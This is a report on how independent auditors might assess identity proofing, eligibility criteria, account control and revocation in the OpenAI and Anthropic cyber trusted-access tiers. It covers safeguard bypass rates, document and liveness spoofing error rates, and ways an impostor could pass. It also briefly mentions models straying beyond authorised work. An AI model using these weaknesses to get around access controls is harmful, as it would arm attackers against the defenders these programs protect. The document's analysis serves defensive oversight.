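# Independent Audits of Identity Checks and Access Decisions in Trusted-Access Programs for Dual-Use AI

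## Trusted-access programs and what an audit of them would examine

In a trusted-access program, an AI company gives vetted users stronger models, or fewer refusals, than ordinary users get. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for cybersecurity. Applicants show who they are and describe their work, and if the company approves them, its models will help them with tasks that the models refuse to do for everyone else. An audit of such a program independently examines whether the vetting exists and works, judged against written criteria. It considers the models only as what the vetting protects.

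The gates exist because some of what these models can do is dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves both protection and harm.

### Why companies began to sort users

A flaw in Google's Chrome browser shows the difficulty. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, to study V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler might treat it as within bounds and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects, and possibly run code inside the browser. Escaping V8's sandbox would generally take a second flaw, and the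 model found one. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability. Someone planning to attack Chrome users would have wanted the same work from the model, up to the point where the researchers reported the findings.

The simplest response is to refuse, so companies train their models to decline certain requests and add classifiers, which are automated filters that screen what users ask for. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Much of the burden falls on defenders. By August 2026, many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can stop legitimate defensive work.

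Vetting would be unnecessary if a filter could block misuse without blocking legitimate work. But Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest model's cyber capabilities. It later released a version of that model, Claude Fable 5, to the public by having it block dual-use cyber work. This made the safeguards stronger but less precise, since defenders also do dual-use work.

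Even better filters might never close the gap on their own. One prompt that OpenAI published is a request for a tool that gets past the prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple's computers, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A penetration tester, someone whom a company hires to attack its own systems, might send exactly the same request as a thief. The two differ in who employs them, whether the machine's owner has agreed, and what they have done before, and a prompt contains no trustworthy evidence of any of this. A company that judges requests by their content alone therefore has to decide how many defenders it will block for each attacker it stops. A company that also knows who is asking can block fewer defenders for each attacker. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) starts from the premise that defenders should get advanced capabilities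 broadly but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

This argument is good, but its step from identity to intent is weak. A passport check that confirms someone's name cannot establish that they will attack only systems whose owners have consented, and a real employee of a real security firm can still misuse the tool. Identity checks are more dependable as a way for the company to trace, exclude and perhaps sue the person afterwards. OpenAI's terms for corporate members reflect this by making the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The customer must also cover third-party claims arising from misuse of those credentials, unless it is a government body that cannot lawfully agree to do so. Vetting people also does not address the risk that a model strays outside the authorised work by itself, which OpenAI names alongside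 misuse when it discusses models with reduced safeguards.

A partial alternative to vetting is to give users a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that these users pose much less risk, because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly. Anthropic's code-scanning service, for example, gives customers a list of findings but doesn't let them prompt the model. Many defenders can use such products without being vetted, but penetration testers still need direct access because their work consists of the steps that these products hide.

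### The programs in outline

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Instead of releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, it gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations to test against their own products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not test it first. Glasswing began with around 50 partners. Aydogan's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (2026) reported that by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. A separate scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, reduced the blocks on vetted security teams' use of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models,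 which are less capable at cyber work than Mythos.

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two under the second name. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) report that existing Glasswing members move into the new top tier, and Help Net Security adds that they need no new approval for the models they already use. An auditor who sampled only recent applications would therefore miss some of the accounts with the widest access, because they entered under an older procedure.

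OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up to support it, many of them banks and security firms. By mid-May it had launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative. CyberScoop described three levels of access: the general model GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access, and a more permissive variant for authorised attack testing. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On 5 November it announced a stronger security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, releasing it at first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

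The table shows the tiers in late 2026, as described in OpenAI's customer overview of Daybreak and Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Company and tier | Work it is meant for | Can individuals apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work: reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Yes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attack testing and exploit development, with specialised cyber models | No |
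| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defensive work, including confirming that a vulnerability is real | Yes |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and exploit development | No |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | No |

Both schemes concern cybersecurity. Anthropic states that approval leaves its safeguards in other fields, research biology among them, in force at every tier.

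Approval for a defensive tier unlocks far less than approval for an attack-testing tier. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. In a different test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With Defense Access, the safeguards intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

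These are the companies' own tests, and Anthropic's is small, but they suggest that a false approval, meaning access for someone the company should have refused, does much more harm at the upper tiers. The lower tiers accept individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, so errors there are probably more numerous but individually less harmful. An auditor would want to examine both, but with limited time should start with the upper tiers.

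### How long a gate is worth having

A serious objection to trusted-access programs is that they may not keep capabilities from attackers for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. After release, its developer cannot check who uses it or withdraw the copies, and users can remove its refusals. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one within months, an attacker can use it without passing an identity check.

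Anthropic largely accepts the premise. It has described the purpose of Glasswing as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors. In June, as Aydogan reported, the company warned that systems with similar powers could be widely available within six to 12 months, which would put the end of that period between December 2026 and June 2027. These dates are approximate, because the forecast comes from a company that sells security products and concerns wide availability in general rather than open weights in particular. It is probably still the right rough timescale to plan around, if only because Anthropic has some interest in believing that its lead will last longer.

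The gate's effect depends on the gap between the gated model and the best model that an attacker can get without approval. When the gap is wide, a false approval gives an impostor capabilities they could not have had otherwise. As the gap narrows, that harm shrinks towards zero, but the harm from a false refusal, where a company denies access to someone who met its rules, does not shrink with it. A defender without access works with a blocked model while the attacker works with an unblocked one of nearly the same strength. According to The Vanguard USA, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A gate that made sense at a model's launch can therefore do net harm a year later, even if it works just as well.

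The usual reply is that a few months are worth a great deal, and some evidence supports this. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical severity. CNA reports that Anthropic considers the count far too low because it rests on a survey of a limited number of partners. But the figures do not show how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed, and any left unpatched will still be open to attack when the early-access period ends. The figures also support giving defenders early access more than they support any particular way of keeping attackers out.

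A better reply, to my mind the decisive one for auditing, is that the gap keeps reopening.

 

Companies replace their models every few months and use the same vetting procedure to control access to each new one. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber within 2026, and Anthropic's tiers also cover its future models. The open-weight objection implies that restricting access to any one model is useful only for a limited time. It is a much weaker objection to a reliable vetting procedure, provided that the leading companies keep some lead over open-weight models.

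An audit should therefore examine the procedure that carries over from model to model, because findings about admissions to a single model become outdated. An auditor who began in December 2026 and took nine months would report after Anthropic's forecast window had closed. The audit should also count false refusals as a separate type of error, because their relative importance grows as open-weight models improve. It should not conclude much from a low number of detected impostors, which could mean that the checks work, that they miss impostors, or that attackers have found an equally good alternative and stopped applying.

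### What an audit would test

Several other kinds of checks on these programs already exist and are easily mistaken for an audit of identity checks and access decisions. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards. The two institutes could carry out this model evaluation perfectly without learning anything about who holds an account.

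Certification is closer to an audit, but it needs a published standard and covers only what that standard covers. Anthropic accepts a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as part of the evidence from a company's in-house attack-testing team. The certificate supports the applicant's claim to run a serious security program, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic applies its admission rules correctly. Internal review can examine that, and both OpenAI and Anthropic review applications and can reopen them. However, the company doing the review writes the rules, holds the evidence and decides what to disclose about the result. An auditor must at least be able to obtain the evidence and report the result independently of the company. Neither OpenAI's overview of Daybreak nor Anthropic's help article mentions an outside audit of the vetting.

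An audit also needs a claim to test. On its application page for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI says that it does not expect the vetting to prevent all misuse, but that the vetting, combined with its existing cybersecurity measures, substantially reduces the risk of harm. This statement is honest, but it would be a poor audit criterion because it does not quantify "substantially" or specify a baseline. Vetting reduces risk compared with opening the model to everyone, but raises it compared with refusing everyone. The claim also covers the vetting and the other measures together, so no finding about the vetting alone could confirm or refute it.

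The way around this problem is to replace the broad claim with narrower ones about the verification pipeline, which runs from application to the end of access. The pipeline has four stages, and each can fail while the others work.

Identity proofing establishes that the applicant is a particular real person or organisation, though a good forgery defeats it. OpenAI requires checks of applicants' identity documents and basic company details. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number as well. An auditor would test whether the people and companies on the approved list exist and are the ones who applied.

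The company then decides whether an identified applicant is eligible, meaning that they have a legitimate need. OpenAI weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and Anthropic reviews candidates for its top tier together with the US government. A criminal with a genuine passport would pass the identity check but should be rejected at this stage. An audit would test whether the company follows its own written rules when it rejects applicants as well as when it admits them.

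Account control restricts access to the people who were approved. It includes checking at each login that the user is the approved person (authentication) and limiting account sharing. An attacker who steals a properly vetted engineer's credentials bypasses the first two stages.

Revocation ends access when the grounds for granting it no longer hold, for example because a researcher has changed employer or a firm has broken the rules. Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their own discretion. An auditor can easily verify that right from the companies' documents, but would also need to find out how quickly each company notices a reason to use it.

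The criteria at every stage need a date because they can change. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, according to its overview, OpenAI no longer accepted individual applications for Red, though some individuals might have access as an exception. An individual might therefore have Red access by mistake, as an exception, or because they were approved under earlier rules, and an auditor could only tell which from the records.

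Auditors also need to separate what the company checked from what the applicant declared. Much of the pipeline relies on declarations. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. Anthropic requires organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they use company-controlled devices and carry out background checks. An attestation gives the company grounds to remove a customer that it catches lying, but the auditor would have to ask for evidence that the company looks for false attestations.

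## Checking that applicants are who they say they are

Identity proofing relies less on applicants' own declarations than the other stages do, because a passport or company registration exists independently of the person who presents it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, an identity vendor that checks documents and faces for them. Such checks have published standards and measurable error rates, so this stage is probably the easiest to audit.

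### One applicant's path through the check

Suppose a freelance security researcher applies for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's defensive tier. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides identity proofing into three steps. Resolution would collect enough information to single out the researcher. Validation would confirm that the researcher's identity evidence is genuine and its details are accurate. Verification would confirm that the evidence belongs to the person presenting it.

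The researcher needs a paid plan and a hardware security key before OpenAI lets her start the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check includes a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals such as the health of her device. KYC, a practice taken from banking, means identifying customers and judging their risk before serving them.

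OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers identity checks for several of its products, requires an applicant to photograph an original, physical, unexpired government document that shows her full name, date of birth and portrait. OpenAI rejects photocopies, scans, screenshots and mobile driver's licences.

Software then looks for signs of forgery. Under the NIST guidelines, it must check the document's format and security features, compare any machine-readable strip with the printed text, and confirm that the camera captured a physical document rather than a picture of one. The vendor must also confirm details such as the name and ID number with the issuing agency or another reliable source. OpenAI does not publish which of these checks Persona performs.

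If OpenAI requests a selfie, a liveness check is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. An attacker might use a presentation attack, such as holding a photograph up to the camera or wearing a mask, or an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and feeds forged video straight into the software. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every type of remote proofing has some vulnerability to injection. They require vendors to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and similar signs, and these checks may be part of what OpenAI means by device health.

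Next, face-matching software scores how similar the selfie is to the portrait on the ID and accepts any score above a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine applicants.

Banks' KYC checks usually include searching sanctions lists and other watchlists. OpenAI mentions compliance and risk screening for businesses but does not publish which lists it or Persona searches when checking individuals. NIST's guidelines require searching death records, which can expose someone using a dead person's identity. They also recommend checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new device and whether the same device has made other applications.

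Persona's result then goes back to OpenAI. In the forum thread *Cyber authentication failure*, a reply quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that OpenAI will refresh the applicant's status as soon as the process finishes. But passing Persona's check does not guarantee approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reported completing the check and then repeatedly seeing a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. This is one person's account. The reported message combines failed identity proofing with refusal on other grounds, and an auditor would need OpenAI's internal records to tell which applied, since OpenAI does not let its support staff disclose the checks behind a result.

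Errors can also favour the applicant. OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed their access, and it asked them to apply again. It said the error was its own but did not explain what had gone wrong or how many accounts were affected. The removals suggest that some people had been using the tier without a valid check. An auditor who examined only Persona's software could miss such a fault, so auditors should also compare Persona's results with OpenAI's list of approved accounts.

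### How an organisation proves its identity

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that used its API by checking one person's government ID. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI therefore learned the name of someone connected with the account but little about the organisation.

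OpenAI now has a separate business check. The applicant gives the organisation's legal name and address and, if asked, its registration or tax number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with government records. A match shows that the company exists, but in many countries anyone can look up a company's name and number, so an impostor could copy them.

The program therefore has to confirm that the applicant is connected to the company. It can ask the applicant to prove control of the company's internet domain, usually by adding a code to the domain's public settings. This helps show that the applicant can act through the company's systems. However, a fraudster can register a domain that resembles a real company's, so a reviewer must also confirm that the domain belongs to the registered company. OpenAI verifies domains for some accounts but does not list domain control among its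 requirements for the business check.

The person who signs also needs authority to act for the company. A junior employee may have a genuine work email address but no right to accept OpenAI's terms. OpenAI may ask for information showing that the person is authorised, while Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the representative's photo ID alongside the company's details. The ID confirms who the representative is, but not that they can act for the company. A reviewer could check this authority by contacting the company through details found independently of the application.

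For enterprise customers, OpenAI may replace the individual ID check with its own organisation-level intake. Daybreak Red does not take individual applications, so customers with access to the strongest models probably enter through this intake, the route OpenAI publishes least about.

### What the standards require

The NIST guidelines bind US federal agencies, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. Temoshok and colleagues define three identity assurance levels (IALs) in the guidelines, based on the strength of the evidence and the rigour of the checks. Fair evidence includes a bank account, a phone account or an employee card. A physical driver's licence is strong evidence. Superior evidence, such as a modern passport with a chip, contains data that the issuer has digitally signed.

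| Level | Evidence | Setting | Threats it is meant to resist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAL1 | One fair, strong or superior item | Remote or on site | Automated mass applications, invented identities, stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | One superior item, two strong items, or one strong and one fair | Remote or on site | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and social engineering |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a stored biometric sample such as a face image | On site, with a trained agent | Also advanced forgery, theft and social engineering |

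At every level, the checker must confirm the applicant's main details with a reliable source and confirm that the applicant owns the evidence. It must also notify the applicant at a validated address or phone number, so that the real owner of a stolen identity can object. The guidelines do not allow the checker to verify identity by asking personal questions, such as where the applicant used to live.

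The guidelines cover only natural persons, so they are a poor fit for Daybreak Red. The nearest European standard, TS 119 461 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), also covers organisations and people acting for them. ETSI wrote it mainly for providers of electronic signatures and related services. The standard has a baseline and an extended level, and each sets requirements for collecting evidence, validating it and tying it to the applicant.

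The UK digital identity and attributes trust framework draws on the government's Good Practice Guide 45. Under this guide, a checker scores the strength of the evidence, whether it is genuine, how long the identity has been active, the risk of fraud, and whether the applicant matches the identity. Different combinations of scores give low, medium, high or very high confidence. The activity score helps detect invented identities, which often have little history.

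ISO/IEC 30107-3 is much narrower. It specifies how laboratories should test liveness checks against presentation attacks and report the errors, but it does not set a pass mark or cover injection attacks. NIST sets its own pass mark and requires vendors to test using the ISO method.

Separate bodies assess vendors against these standards. In the United States, the non-profit Kantara Initiative certifies identity services against the NIST guidelines, and accredited laboratories such as iBeta test liveness software under ISO/IEC 30107-3. Accredited certification bodies assess vendors against the UK framework and ETSI's standard.

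### Which level the published steps appear to meet

OpenAI's published rules for individuals most closely resemble IAL1. They require one physical ID, and a driver's licence alone is enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2. A passport alone could satisfy IAL2's evidence rule only if Persona verifies the digital signature on its chip. Otherwise it counts as strong evidence, like the licence. OpenAI's instructions mention taking a clear image of the ID but not reading a chip.

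Both companies also reject mobile driver's licences, which NIST lists as superior evidence. The rule may help keep out screenshots of fake digital cards, but it excludes some of the hardest documents to forge.

The checks may not meet even IAL1, which requires applicants to prove that the document is theirs. Matching a selfie to the document's portrait would prove this, but OpenAI requires a selfie only "if requested", and Anthropic tells applicants that they "may" have to take one. Without a selfie, Persona would need another method, such as sending a code to a validated address linked to the document. Otherwise, someone with a stolen licence could pass.

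The actual checks may be stronger than the published ones. For example, a confirmed phone account would count as fair evidence, and combined with a driver's licence it would meet the evidence rule for IAL2. Persona's *Public sector* advertises IAL2 compliance to government agencies, but that does not show which checks OpenAI has bought. IAL3 is the only level that a remote check clearly cannot meet, because it requires an attended session at a controlled site.

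An outsider cannot settle the question without knowing Persona's settings, the records it consults and how often it makes mistakes. Neither company's help article on verification includes an assurance level or an error rate. The companies have good reasons to keep the exact settings secret, but those reasons hardly apply to the assurance level. Publishing the level would give an auditor a claim to test. IAL2 seems a reasonable minimum, because it is the lowest level meant to resist forged and stolen documents.

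### Error rates and a worked example

Each of the main measures is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of cases in which that error was possible. The limits in the table come from Temoshok and colleagues.

| Measure | Formula | NIST limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match rate | Comparisons of different people accepted ÷ all comparisons of different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate | Comparisons of the same person rejected ÷ all comparisons of the same person | 1 in 100 |
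| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Spoofs classified as live faces ÷ all spoofs of that type | None |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Live faces classified as spoofs ÷ all live faces | None |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | Spoofs of another person accepted by the whole face check ÷ all such spoofs | Below 7% |
| Document false acceptance rate | Fraudulent documents accepted ÷ all fraudulent documents processed | 10% |
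| Document false rejection rate | Genuine documents rejected ÷ all genuine documents processed | 10% |

Laboratories calculate APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average could hide a serious weakness to one of them.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are using an identity that isn't theirs. Assume the system performs exactly at NIST's limits, that it wrongly classifies 3% of live faces as spoofs, and that errors at different checks are independent. The mix of impostors below is invented for illustration.

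| Applicants | Number | Expected to pass on one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 8,556 |
| Forged document with the impostor's own photo | 40 | 3.8 |
| Stolen document, impostor's own face | 30 | 0.003 |
| Stolen document, spoofed face | 20 | 1.3 |
| Borrowed identity, with the real owner completing the check | 10 | 8.6 |

The system wrongly rejects about 1,344 genuine applicants. The document check rejects 990 of them, the liveness check about 267 and the face match about 86. It also passes about 14 impostors, or roughly one in every 620 people it approves.

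The face match has by far the strictest limit, but it matters only when the face and the document belong to different people. A forger who puts their own photo on a document will match it. If the real owner completes the check and then hands over the account, every measurement can be correct. The owner might be an accomplice or a victim, and NIST's guidelines give the example of a victim who sends identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer.

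Allowing retries lets more genuine applicants pass, and more forgers too. With three independent attempts each, only about 25 genuine applicants would still fail, but about ten of the 40 forgers would pass instead of four. Real attempts are not independent, since a worn licence may fail every time, but the trade-off remains. Anthropic allows multiple attempts and OpenAI sometimes offers another, so an auditor should calculate error rates per applicant as well as per attempt.

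### How commercial products have performed

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service, studied how remote identity checks perform across demographic groups. Its *Equity study on remote identity proofing* describes a test of five commercial products with about 4,000 participants. Participants supplied demographic and personal information, a photo of their ID and a selfie, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

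One product wrongly failed 10.5% of participants (±4.5 percentage points) and another wrongly failed 53.1% (±8.2 points), as Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reported. If an AI company used the second product to check the 9,900 genuine applicants in the example, it would wrongly reject more than 5,000 of them on the first attempt.

Two of the five products performed equitably across age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone. Two others performed worse for at least one group, and Nextgov reported that one product had higher false rejection rates for Black participants.

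"Equitable" here means that the researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference between groups, which doesn't rule out a real one. The product with the 10.5% failure rate was rated equitable. NIST requires that a biometric system perform no more than 25% worse for any group than for the overall population. If that rule applied to the whole check, the highest failure rate allowed for any group using this product would be about 13.1%. But the margin of error reached 15%, so a group could have exceeded the limit without the study detecting it.

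The study did not name the products, but a GSA privacy assessment listed six companies involved in the work. Persona was not one of them, so the results are better evidence about the industry than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also tested how well products stop impostors. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally tested 16 systems that compared selfies with ID portraits on ordinary smartphones, with 1,632 volunteers taking part, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all of the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that some had trouble even cropping the face from the ID.

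Look-alikes remain a problem. In *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, Paravision claims that it was the only vendor to meet the rally's most demanding goal, a false match rate below 0.01%. Paravision is reporting its own success, but if the claim is right, the example above is too optimistic about stolen documents, because a careful thief would choose a document whose owner looks like them.

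Liveness checks did better. The best of 18 products in the rally let no spoofs through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But in an earlier round of DHS tests, products needed to reject fewer genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. A spoof detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which genuine users are rejected (BPCER).

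The document results were much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one system that rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones, above NIST's limit. Another accepted just under 5.7% of fraudulent documents but missed one of the rally's other thresholds. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so a forgery was more likely to pass than a real ID.

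DHS published these results under code numbers, so they cannot establish how well Persona detects forgeries, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look first. Even NIST's 10% limit may be too loose for a trusted-access program. A benefits agency can absorb some fraud across millions of small payments, but an attacker may need only one approved account to misuse a restricted model.

### What a vendor's certificate does not show

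A certificate applies to the version of a product that a laboratory tested, and an AI company may configure the product differently. Configuration can be difficult even for competent vendors. In an earlier DHS test, the vendors of most systems had trouble setting a threshold that would achieve a target false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. An auditor would need to confirm that OpenAI's applicants go through the tested version and settings.

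Login.gov shows how a working service can differ from a recognised standard. In 2023, GSA's Inspector General found that the service did not fully follow NIST's guidelines, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* reported that an outside organisation later flagged many potentially fraudulent accounts that had passed Login.gov's identity proofing.

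Even a perfect identity check would not settle the main question of whether an applicant's work is legitimate. Biometric Update describes Persona's process as helping OpenAI decide whether an account belongs to a real user doing legitimate cybersecurity work, but the document and face checks can only help establish that the user is real. Temoshok and colleagues expressly leave decisions about who is entitled to a service outside their guidelines. A criminal with a genuine passport should pass identity proofing, and a more accurate vendor would pass that person more reliably.

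## Deciding who qualifies and who is refused

The company can confirm who an applicant is, but no document can prove how they will use the model. The company therefore relies on indirect evidence: the applicant's stated use, employer, track record, region, age and signed promises.

Age and region are the easiest of these to audit. OpenAI refuses anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. An auditor could test both rules by comparing the approved list with the birth dates and countries recorded at verification. But neither rule has much to do with intent, since the age limit excludes a 17-year-old who reports bugs for rewards but not an adult extortionist.

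A stated use is much more relevant to whether someone should get access, but an attacker can easily invent one, for example by copying a real penetration tester's job description. Employers and track records are more useful because someone other than the applicant can confirm them.

### Individuals and organisations

OpenAI weighs an applicant's intended use, but its published checklist for individuals covers only a paid plan, account security, a hardware key and identity verification. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* likewise tells individual users only to verify their identity. OpenAI may consider more than it lists. Judging by the published steps, however, the identity check seems to be the main test of eligibility for individuals who want Daybreak Blue, so a criminal with a genuine passport would face few other obstacles.

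Anthropic also asks individuals to describe their security work. It has in mind independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws in exchange for rewards). These people often have public profiles, and Anthropic prefers links it can check independently.

Organisations answer more questions. OpenAI's intake form asks about the organisation, its contact person, its existing relationship with OpenAI and its professional use of the models. The signatory must also attest that they have authority to sign. OpenAI then allows use only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Access for government customers is narrower. Contractors may use it to support an approved government mission, but not for their own corporate security or product development.

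Approving one organisation can admit many people. Enterprises can ask OpenAI to give a whole team access, and on Anthropic's Team plan an approval applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. An auditor should therefore sample organisations separately from individuals and record how many people each approval let in.

Anthropic also assesses the use separately from the applicant. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access still needs another approval for each service before it can use the model for clients. If the firm runs a managed service, its staff must review everything the client receives, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

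### What separates Daybreak Blue from Red

The tiers cover different work and reduce refusals on different models. Under Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra, another of its models. It reduces refusals on Astra only under Red.

Every Red organisation may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber, the newer and stronger model, needs a separate approval. An auditor who tested only admission to Red would miss that second decision.

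OpenAI has changed its criteria for the most permissive access several times. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its February 2026 launch post, offered security teams an invite-only route to more permissive models. In May, OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI now lets members of its partner program have Blue or Red "depending on their needs", according to its post *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

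"Needs" is a weak criterion because almost any security firm can describe a need for the stronger model. The infrastructure rule was clearer, but it favoured a power company over a volunteer who maintains a software library that the company uses. In April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A company that restricts its strongest models has to pick them, but it can do so by a written rule, and an auditor can check whether it follows that rule.

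### What Anthropic accepts as evidence

Anthropic publishes far more detailed criteria for its attack-testing tiers. The table shows the evidence Anthropic requests from each kind of applicant for Red Team Access. CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and FIRST is an international association of incident response teams.

| Applicant | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| In-house attack-testing team | Proof of a security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and certified staff, public work or a redacted test report |
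| Testing firm | Any one of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full FIRST membership, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least one year old; public information about its services; two testers with attack-testing certifications; and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference |
| Government attack-testing team | As for an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

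An auditor could look most of this up for a sample of approved firms. Anthropic tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, so the auditor could also check whether reviewers accepted either one anyway.

The most likely weak point is the CVE credit, which names whoever reported a vulnerability. A firm with one recent credit needs no other item from its row, while a firm without one must meet four requirements. A credit proves some skill at finding flaws, which a criminal group may also have, but not that the firm tests only with its clients' consent. Anthropic warns that matching a row doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may ask for more. An auditor should find out how many firms were approved on a CVE credit alone.

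For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain which work Red Team Access blocks.

In October 2026, Anthropic also published reasons for refusal, including the nature of an organisation's work, the difficulty of confirming who it is, its legal environment, its customers and the tier it wants. The legal environment matters because a government might compel a company to hand over its access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they may pass the capabilities on.

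These reasons are sensible, but they leave reviewers wide discretion. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a contractor that gets half its revenue from a defence ministry "primarily" serves the military. They could also disagree about whether caution requires asking for another document or refusing access outright.

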